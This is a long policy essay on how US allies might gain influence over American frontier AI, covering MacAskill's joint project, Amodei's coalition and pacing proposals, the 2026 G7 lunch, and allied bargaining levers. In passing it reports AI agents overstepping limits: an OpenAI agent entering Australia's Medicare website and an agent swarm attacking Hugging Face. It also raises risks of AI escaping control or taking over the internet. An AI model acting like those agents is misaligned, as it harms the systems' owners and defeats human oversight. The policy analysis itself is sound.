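MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and might fall behind competitors or make a mistake that let AI escape human control. To address this, he would let Washington settle most questions by simple majority and have companies do the technical work. That would probably keep the project moving, but by giving the allies less say, especially over training. He also hopes that very large training runs would put the project far enough ahead to withstand some delay. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but he accepts this in exchange for being able to stop and start.

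He also admits that more countries would make secrets harder to keep. The Five Eyes already have procedures for sharing sensitive information, and splitting the key would mean that a thief had to steal from six governments. The data centres are harder to defend, because spreading them across the founding countries gives spies more sites to infiltrate. A project entirely on American soil would be easier to guard but would leave its allied owners less protected against an American seizure.

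Concentration of power is a more fundamental problem. The project would replace several competing companies with one, and a group that captured it would control the most powerful technology. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to abuse that power than a single country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is a good argument against a purely American project, but a less convincing one against well-regulated private companies, which can check one another by competing. These checks also offer little to countries outside the coalition, since the members could agree to exploit everyone else. MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it as perhaps the only version that Washington would accept.

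His other main hesitation is that nobody has governed a technology this way before. Intelsat is the nearest precedent he has found, but its members never banned everyone else from building something that companies were already selling. He expects many of the proposal's specifics to be wrong, and wrote it in unusual detail so that others could find the mistakes.

MacAskill has since become less sure that the project is desirable. In a footnote to Forethought's text, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will make their models safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. He does not plan to continue this work, but he still wants someone to develop the best version of an international project in advance, in case a sudden event makes governments want one quickly.

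## The coalition of democracies that AI company heads put to the G7

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition of democracies to President Trump and the other G7 leaders over lunch. The coalition would be a looser arrangement than the joint ownership in MacAskill's plan, which is still a draft. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been developing the idea of a coalition since 2024. His fullest version offers allies chips, defence and common safety rules, but gives them no vote on American decisions about AI and no right to be consulted.

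### The entente of 2024

Amodei first proposed such a coalition in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how much good AI could do. He called the strategy an "entente". According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an admiring summary, democracies would take the economic and military lead, reduce the risk of conquest by autocracies and turn their superiority in AI into a permanent advantage. Aschenbrenner had published a similar plan four months earlier.

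The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the whole approach in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it fundamentally flawed and against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Amodei's later writing lends this some support. By 2026 he was more worried that companies would lose control of their AI systems, and a lead over China does not protect against that.

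### What members would share and withhold

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, gives the most detailed version of the coalition. He thinks another year or two of progress at the present rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines 100 million of them, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, and so on. A country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore thinks governments are wrong to treat AI as an ordinary matter of trade policy, where the aim is to spread their own technology around the world.

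Members of the coalition would work together in six areas.

| Area | What members would do | What an ally would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries | A secure supply |
| Safety | Coordinate their rules on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and track terrorists who misuse AI | Compatible standards and lessons from other regulators |
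| Economic benefits | Use trade policy and common medical approvals to spread the benefits of AI | Earlier use of products such as new drugs |
| Defence | Produce enough cyber defences, drones and classified computing power, and share intelligence | Protection from adversaries' AI |
| Civil liberties | Reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it | The same promise from every member, including the United States |
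| Employment | Coordinate economic support if AI destroys jobs | Help with a crisis that could spread across borders |

The coalition would start with democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and wants to make staying outside steadily less attractive. In a policy paper the month before, Anthropic had explained its reason for denying chips to China. It argued that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and stay close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic said the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both.

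Allies would give up some of their freedom to trade in exchange for secure chips. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, would have to stop selling chipmaking equipment to customers the coalition considered adversaries. Washington would gain too, since no ally could then undercut its export controls.

The safety rules come closest to joint planning. Amodei wants national standards compatible enough that a company can comply with all of them, but he does not say who would write them. Allied officials could influence what an American company had to test before releasing a model if they helped draft the standards. If their governments just copied standards written by the US government, the main effect would be to reduce the companies' compliance work.

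Amodei's only general rule about authority is that the coalition would consist of sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". This would protect allies from having American rules imposed on them, but it would also protect Washington from its allies' interference with American companies, which are an American affair. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department used this authority to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, an order that nothing in the six areas would clearly have forbidden.

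Amodei models his proposed domestic rules on the American aviation regulator. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government could block or reverse a release. The comparison also suggests an option for allies that he does not draw out. European regulators can bar an American airliner from European airspace even if the American regulator has approved it, and in 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the Americans did. An ally could pass a similar law on AI models without joining a coalition, though the law would apply only in that country.

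Amodei also worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies, and he wants checks on both, including courts, legislation and the independent trust that helps govern Anthropic. He does not suggest allied governments as another check, although they could serve as one because an American president has less control over them than over an American company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, who commented on his drafts, had helped write the Hoover Institution's plan for a secret allied testing group. Amodei's coalition has no equivalent group, although he wants regulators and intelligence agencies to cooperate more closely.

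### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met the AI executives on 17 June, the last day of their summit at Évian-les-Bains in France, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* lists Lutnick, the commerce secretary behind the order, among the American officials who came with Trump. The heads of smaller companies from the other G7 countries also attended, including those of Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI, according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

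The lunch was closed to the press, so much of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told CNBC (2026) that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both proposed U.S.-led international cooperation on AI. Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on a trade in chips and components that excluded China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). He also named cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence as risks to tackle together.

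Access to models was a significant addition. In his essay a week earlier, Amodei had listed chips and chipmaking equipment among the things members would share, but not models. The order of 12 June had since shown how quickly an ally could lose access to them.

An Axios article, republished in Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), made some of the executives' words public. Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Hassabis asked for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with "the international democratic community". Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and give nations a place to cooperate. He also said OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law, though it appreciated the sovereignty of the other democracies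 in the room.

PYMNTS credits all three men with the call for an American-led coalition, but CNBC's sources named only Amodei and Hassabis. Altman wanted standards that the whole world would accept, and the published part of his proposal neither excludes China nor puts Washington in charge. He may still be closer to the other two than this suggests. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that even leaders from outside the United States accepted that the country could take a leading role in setting standards. Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026) reports that Altman also wanted G7 countries to have AI tools for cyber defence.

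Altman's forum was probably the best of the three for an ally that wanted a say. It would provide information that did not come from the developer or the American government, and allied officials could help write the testing standards. Hassabis offered allies cooperation with an American-led body, and Amodei offered mainly supply and protection. The next day, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare website. Even Altman's forum would have helped Australia only if its standards covered how companies run their tests as well as what they measure.

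### Canada's answer

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead a coalition, according to one of CNBC's sources and another person familiar with the discussions. His office did not respond to CNBC's questions, and no published text shows what he thought Canada would get in return.

Carney was also preparing in case American leadership went badly. On his way to the summit he told reporters that the order against Anthropic showed a need to "build out and diversify", and he said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", as Chan reported. Earlier that month his government had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The two positions are compatible, because Canada could join an American coalition for the models it needs now and help build other models in case Washington withdraws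 access.

The Europeans were warier. President Macron accepted that advanced models carry security risks but called the American restrictions "a bad thing" in some respects, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Exame reports that he warned AI developers would suffer if a government could turn them off overnight. It also cites Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who thought the order had changed everything. Several G7 countries had already planned to invest in their own AI, but they had assumed they would still have access to American technology.

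### What the summit adopted

The lunch lasted two hours and ended without a formal commitment. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) also reports no binding outcome. According to the G7 Research Group, the leaders did adopt nine statements at the summit, on subjects including geopolitics and the fight against cancer.

AI received less attention. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that, in a joint statement on the final day, the leaders promised closer coordination and told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. It adds that the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. The study would give allies information and the scheme would have given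 them access, but neither would let them influence the decision to train or release a model.

Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the seating plan differently. In comments that Exame relays from CNBC, she said that heads of state can now make credible promises about AI only with the cooperation, if not the approval, of a few executives. If she is right, an agreement among the seven governments would have been incomplete without the companies. Like the governments, the companies left Évian without promising anything.

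### What the companies stood to gain

All three men were asking governments for arrangements that could make their companies richer. Sharing American technology within a coalition would give the companies customers in allied countries, and denying chips to China would hold back their strongest foreign competitors. Anthropic also had a more urgent interest, because it was still negotiating with the administration over the order that had shut down its two newest models. Two of the three companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026).

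Anthropic was one of the companies whose heads proposed the coalition to the G7. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that by September Anthropic was leading the AI race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting an industry with so much at stake regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

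This is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the coalition, but a coalition could still be a good idea. Some of Amodei's proposals would cost his company money. He wants the government to be able to block a release, including one of Anthropic's, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. A sceptic could answer that a rich company can meet strict rules more easily than a new one can. Proposals that cost Anthropic nothing, such as restrictions on Chinese competitors, probably deserve the most suspicion, because the company would have reason to support them even if they did little for safety.

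### The September plan to slow down

By September Amodei had changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

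He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

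Allied governments have little to do in the second step, because most of the companies are American. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. The most important support would therefore come from Washington. Allies could gain more from the first step if the evaluators had to report an incident to the country it affected. Australia might then have heard about the Medicare breach sooner, provided the evaluators had noticed it.

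Amodei also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but his three steps give Canadian or Japanese voters no way to have one. Cooperation between democracies was shrinking even as he called for more of it, because Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers that same month.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over China "as large as possible", so that they can slow down without giving up the race. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures he wants, including a halt to sales of advanced AI chips to China and action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Allies matter to this plan mainly because chips and access to models can reach China through their territory.

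Altman said he agreed with Amodei on pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump opposed slowing down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). An ally that joined an American-led coalition that month would have done so under a president who rejected the main thing Amodei now wanted the coalition to do.

In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation, including outside audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also restated his three steps with small changes. Democratic governments now join the companies in the second step, which could give allies a larger part. But the third step now names only the United States as the country that should negotiate with China, whereas the September version included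 other democracies. This may just be shorthand, but an ally would want to know which version he meant.

### Pax Silica, the White House accord and the talks with China

Governments had meanwhile made three arrangements that each resemble part of Amodei's plan. The oldest is Pax Silica, a declaration on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres, that the United States signed in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea. Allies have a real role in it as suppliers and customers, but that role gives them no say in what American companies build with the materials they help to secure.

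The White House accord of September 2026 covers the companies' conduct, and allies are not parties to it. Amodei thinks the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Foreigners may benefit from the companies' promise to control what their models do on outside systems, which would protect computers in Australia as well as in the United States. But the accord is voluntary, and if a company broke its promise, Australia would have no standing to complain under it.

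Also in September, around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. Allies are not part of these talks either, but they may still benefit, because an early warning between the two countries with the most powerful models could prevent a crisis that would harm everyone. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which fits his third step.

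The arrangement recalls the Soviet-American agreement of June 1973 that worried West German officials. NATO's members at least had a general promise in the Athens guidelines, but allies have no similar promise about AI. Kumari asks whether the rest of the world can have any say if the two powers set the pace of development. The question applies to Japan and Germany as much as to countries outside any alliance.

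### The case for a universal body

Jordan Ryan would involve a much wider group of countries. In the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, he accepts Amodei's account of how large the danger is, but argues that one coalition cannot govern it alone. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards for testing and reporting, and the designers of the inspections would draw on decades of arms control between rivals. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

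His point about legitimacy is strong. A bank in Kenya could lose its records to a runaway American AI agent as easily as a bank in Canada, and Kenyans would have had no say in the rules that failed to prevent it. Amodei would presumably reply that Kenya is welcome to join, but it would join on terms the founders had already written, and the disadvantage of staying out would grow each year.

Critics of proposals like Ryan's usually answer that universal bodies are slow and easy to block. The General Assembly has 193 members, and its resolutions on such matters do not bind them. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Amodei complains that AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the years Congress takes to act, and a worldwide negotiation would probably take longer. Neither Trump nor Xi signed the world leaders' call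 in September for an AI institution under the United Nations.

This answer justifies starting with a small group, but small groups can be slow too. Seven governments and the heads of the leading companies met in June, days after an emergency that affected all of them, and agreed on a study. A universal body would not necessarily give allies more influence over Washington either, since Washington could refuse to join it or ignore its decisions.

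Verification is harder for Amodei to answer. His embedded evaluators might convince Americans, and perhaps the British and Japanese, that Anthropic was keeping its promises. But China has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, just as Americans would not trust evaluators chosen by a Chinese one. His third step therefore needs inspectors whom both sides accept, and a coalition of democracies cannot supply them on its own.

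## Whether Washington would agree, and what allies could offer or threaten

An allied consultative group, a right of consent and a jointly owned AGI project would all need American agreement. Allies would have to make agreement attractive to Washington or refusal damaging. They have several ways to try, but most would work better for keeping access to models than for gaining a say over how companies develop them.

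### The American case against a say for allies

The danger of leaks is greatest with models that can find flaws in American systems. Mint reported in September 2026 that an official had told Politico the White House wanted to secure those systems before partners such as the British testers got new models. That is a good reason to give American officials a head start of a few weeks, but a weak one for keeping allies out of the discussion, since they could help write rules on testing without using a model.

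Allies could also slow the United States down in its race with China. If a training run needed the consent of ten governments, a cabinet crisis in the Netherlands could delay it for months. This is a strong objection to giving allies a right of consent, but it has little force against consultation with a deadline, because companies plan large training runs well ahead and could ask for comments in the meantime.

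Private ownership makes any promise to allies harder to keep, because Washington would need more control over the AI companies before it could offer allies a say in their decisions. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* suggests that his position is shifting. By October his administration had a framework for new models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats it as effectively a licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If officials do decide who gets new models, they can no longer tell allies that the companies decide.

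The administration's stated policy is to sell American AI to allies. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for spreading American models, hardware and standards around the world and turning the American lead into an "enduring global alliance". This policy replaced President Biden's plan to limit access to computing power worldwide, which provoked a backlash from allies, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that officials have since added an export programme that will fit partner countries' leading AI companies into the American "stack" and arrange finance for buyers. Under this policy, allies are customers and subcontractors with no part in decisions about how models are trained or released.

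American officials see no conflict between selling AI to allies and restricting it. When The National asked whether the restrictions contradicted the purpose of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, a State Department representative said in June 2026 that American dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the group rests on that understanding (*OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to agree global principles for frontier AI, but Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

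### Why Washington might agree

The export policy gives allies leverage, because customers who fear being cut off have a reason to buy elsewhere. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Negele and colleagues cite estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if present trends continue. American companies would need foreign sales to recover that much, and rules on when Washington may cut off an ally would make those sales easier.

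A 2026 Forethought essay on middle powers starts from the premise that the United States needs help against China. Its author finds it unclear which country will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial race that followed, and therefore argues that middle powers should support the United States and insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return.

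Britain's experience in October suggests that Washington will give way when it loses little by doing so. That month, Washington let companies resume early sharing with Britain's AI Security Institute. Narayan, the British minister who had lobbied for this, credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. But the institute is also the best-funded government agency of its kind, and its tests are useful to American companies. Few other allies can offer a comparable summit or comparable testing.

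### Chip-making equipment and components

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build rival machines and failed. South Korea leads in making the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea stopped these exports, American data centres would soon grow more slowly.

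Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could easily use this power against the United States. ASML depends on American technology and staff, particularly in its laser division. Washington also claims control over many foreign goods made with American technology, so refusing to maintain ASML's machines in Taiwan might violate American export rules. Europe relies on the United States for defence, energy and cloud services. Each EU country mostly controls its own exports, so the Dutch government would have to make the threat and would probably bear much of the retaliation.

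In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests a narrower threat. He imagines an allied project to build frontier AI, which would need American chips. Allies would hold back machines and memory only if Washington blocked those chips. Nvidia needs these supplies more directly than the American government does, so it would lobby for trade to continue. Washington might believe this threat because it could satisfy the allies by continuing to allow the chip sales, a much smaller concession than giving them votes on American training runs.

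Brookings advises allies not to use their supply positions to apply pressure at all, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers making the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

### Data centres on allied soil

Forethought suggests that allies build secure data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access to models. Having some of their computing power abroad would also help the companies resist their own government. The host country could cut off the electricity or seize the building, much as NATO countries that host American bombs can keep their pilots on the ground.

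The bargain would give Washington more to lose from a cut-off, but Washington could still impose one. The order of June 2026 applied to foreign users wherever the computers were. Washington could also refuse to license replacement chips, and an ally that seized a data centre would gain little if the company had already deleted the model weights.

Forethought proposes that allies later demand kill switches on data centres inside the United States. If Washington withdrew their access once it had superintelligence, the allies could destroy the machines. MacAskill proposed similar switches for a shared project, but Forethought's would cover American property. It is hard to imagine a president agreeing, especially since an enemy who stole the codes could use them too.

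### Customers and regulators

The EU has about 440 million consumers and is the largest trading partner of the United States. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU could demand assurances about frontier models in return for access to its market. It has made such bargains before. Switzerland, for instance, got partial access on condition that it accept free movement of people. According to Brookings, public bodies in the EU also spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, so governments could reward reliable suppliers without raising new money.

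Europe's market power already gives it some influence over American AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risk assessment and cybersecurity. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to maintain a separate version of their products for Europe. None of this needed Washington's consent, so regulation is one of the few ways to influence a company's conduct directly.

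Forethought argues that the more allies use frontier AI, the more it would cost companies to cut them off. That offers less protection against the American government. On 12 June Anthropic complied with the government the same day, even though it lost every user of its two newest models. Heavy use also leaves allies more exposed. A company that has to drop a foreign hospital loses one customer, but the hospital may lose a system it needs to treat patients.

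### Diplomatic and military support

Allies can back American foreign policy in the hope that Washington will want to keep them strong. They can offer this support quickly, even without an AI industry. However, Washington may accept it without giving anything in return. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, while the administration was still denying it access to the newest models.

Withdrawing support would be dangerous for countries that need American protection. Leicht expects the United States would respond to an allied challenge on AI by escalating in other areas, such as trade and security cooperation. Estonia, for example, could hardly risk a quarrel over model access if the result might be fewer American troops.

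### Shares in the companies

Forethought also suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. The "open global investment" model, proposed in 2025, would make such shareholding the basis of AGI governance. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under their government's regulation and sell shares to individuals, funds and governments around the world. A single country might own up to 20 per cent.

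The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. The company would spread its data centres across several countries to make a seizure harder. The main argument for the model is that property law is older and sturdier than any institution invented for AGI, and that powerful investors would defend the company's independence. The model is also close to existing arrangements, so governments could move towards it without waiting for a treaty.

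A few shareholders might still keep control. In the model's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If the founders held one share in a thousand, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have a narrow majority.

Foreign owners would have even less power over Washington. If Japan had owned a fifth of Anthropic in June 2026, the company would still have had to obey the Commerce Department. Shares would mainly give an ally some of the profits if AI made American companies enormously rich. Those profits would be worth having, but they would not help a Japanese power company that had lost the model it used to check its software.

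### Turning to China

Forethought considers China the only credible alternative for an ally that the United States has cut off. Allies would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of to American customers. The essay admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

The threat works only if an ally could accept the consequences of carrying it out. By turning to China, European governments would strengthen a country that has given Russia material support during its war in Ukraine, and they would still depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. The threat would also confirm American fears about leaks, and Washington is unlikely to share secrets with a government that talks of changing sides. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, warns that the United States and China may leave other countries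 little room once they have settled their own strategies.

Using Chinese models is more practical than supplying China with chips. Brookings points out that some open-weight models are near the frontier and cost very little. Nobody can withdraw a copy that an ally has already downloaded. But Washington may object to steps well short of an alliance with Beijing. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether officials sent it. Brookings thinks the immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but that the wording could also cover an independent project by allies.

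### How long the leverage would last

Forethought argues that allies should bargain now because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows. In the essay's scenario, the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's output after it develops superintelligence. A country that far ahead would hardly need European customers, and could probably make its own lithography machines. Britain's right of consent over nuclear weapons similarly ended in 1948, once Washington no longer needed British help.

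This assumes that the American lead keeps growing. The essay also describes a gentler future, in which AI companies with similar products compete on price. Most of the gains would then go to businesses with the things AI needs to be useful, such as factories, skilled workers and trusted brands. Since most of these are outside the United States, allies with access to frontier AI might stay prosperous and influential indefinitely.

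The author, who lives in Britain and admits to bias, is unsure that stronger middle powers would be good for the world. Stronger middle powers could press the superpowers to slow down, and the world would depend less on one country's political system. But more strong states might also lead to more wars and more races to develop dangerous technology, and make biological attacks harder to prevent. Alerting governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

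### AI that refuses to help subdue other states

Forethought proposes that developers design superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, to protect allies in case they lose their economic and military leverage. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but it could not use its AI to conquer them. On an optimistic view, Washington would give up little by agreeing, since it has no important reason to conquer Japan or Britain, and it would gain their cooperation.

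Allies would find it very hard to check that the promise would last. Even if their inspectors watched the whole training run and confirmed that the model refused such orders, the American government could later retrain it, switch it off, build another model without the restriction or bomb the data centres. The inspectors would therefore have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overcome the protected model. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, which is much harder than checking a technical property of a model.

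The restriction would bind completely only if Americans gave lasting military and political power to an AI they could not overrule. Most Americans would surely object, and so might allies who feared that the AI had some other fault. According to the essay, control would at best pass gradually, with no clear point at which the transfer became irreversible.

It also recommends smaller steps that allies could demand today. Allies could ask to see the written specifications for how powerful models in the American government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. This would give them information and a standard to cite in a dispute, though Washington could change both.

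### The case for building models without Washington

Some authors think allies should not aim for a consultative role in American AI, because it would leave them dependent on models that others design. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing for Uppsala University in August 2026, argue that safety depends on decisions during training, such as whether developers reward a model for honesty, and that a country that only buys models gives up those decisions. They propose that a few countries share the costs and main decisions of a frontier project, then admit others. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers.

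They acknowledge that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and they expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. Distributed training would let Europe train a single model using data centres in different countries, but it would not give Europe more chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest models.

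Their proposal builds on a November 2025 memo whose authors also included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), claims that mid-sized economies can produce frontier models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, amounts that a group of countries could afford.

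The memo's figures on existing chips are less encouraging. In October 2025 the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the American total. But according to the memo, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, though members would probably have to invest far more to keep up.

Leicht thinks the cost of a final training run is misleading, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for the AI agents that now do much of its programming. He estimates an allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

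| What the project would pay for | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, regions and industries, to keep the project popular | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented and borrowed computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Existing AI companies in member countries | $25 billion |
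| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These are Leicht's own rough guesses, and he calls the payments meant to win popularity "effectively a package of bribes". The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and Washington could offer any member investment and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model two years after its launch.

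Washington would have other reasons to oppose the project if the allies published the weights. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that Americans would expect terrorists and hostile states to obtain the model. American companies would also have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

Leicht himself concludes that this will not happen, because no cabinet will stake so much on a technology it still considers speculative. He recommends that allies instead negotiate access to American models and use them well. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best on its subject but warns that it may become a case for doing nothing.

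Brookings proposes a more limited independence, in which allies would share some training runs, computing power and testing, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. They would use American or Chinese models where cheap and secure. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Brookings also expects American pressure, such as threats to make chips harder to buy, so members would need chip reserves and software that they could move between suppliers.

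### Whether middle powers can reach the frontier

These authors largely agree that no middle power could build and sustain a frontier model alone, but they disagree about whether a group could. Abecassis and colleagues think a group could succeed if it pooled its resources and chose its research well. Leicht thinks it could succeed only if it spent like an American company and withstood American pressure. Brookings rules out matching the superpowers in all of AI but supports building some models jointly. Forethought thinks catching up would be very hard and doesn't recommend trying.

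Leicht's estimate seems more realistic for a project that has to stay at the frontier. The five large data centres the EU was planning in late 2025 would have held about 500,000 advanced chips, a sixth of what he thinks the project needs. He also accounts for the political drawbacks, which Abecassis and colleagues mostly leave out.

He is less convincing when he dismisses models that stay a few months behind. He argues that if Washington closes off frontier models, followers won't be able to see or copy them, and if it doesn't, allies might as well buy American. But in 2026 Washington cut off access, restored some of it and kept the power to cut it off again. An allied agency with its own slightly older model could have kept looking for flaws in hospital software during the 18 days of the June order.
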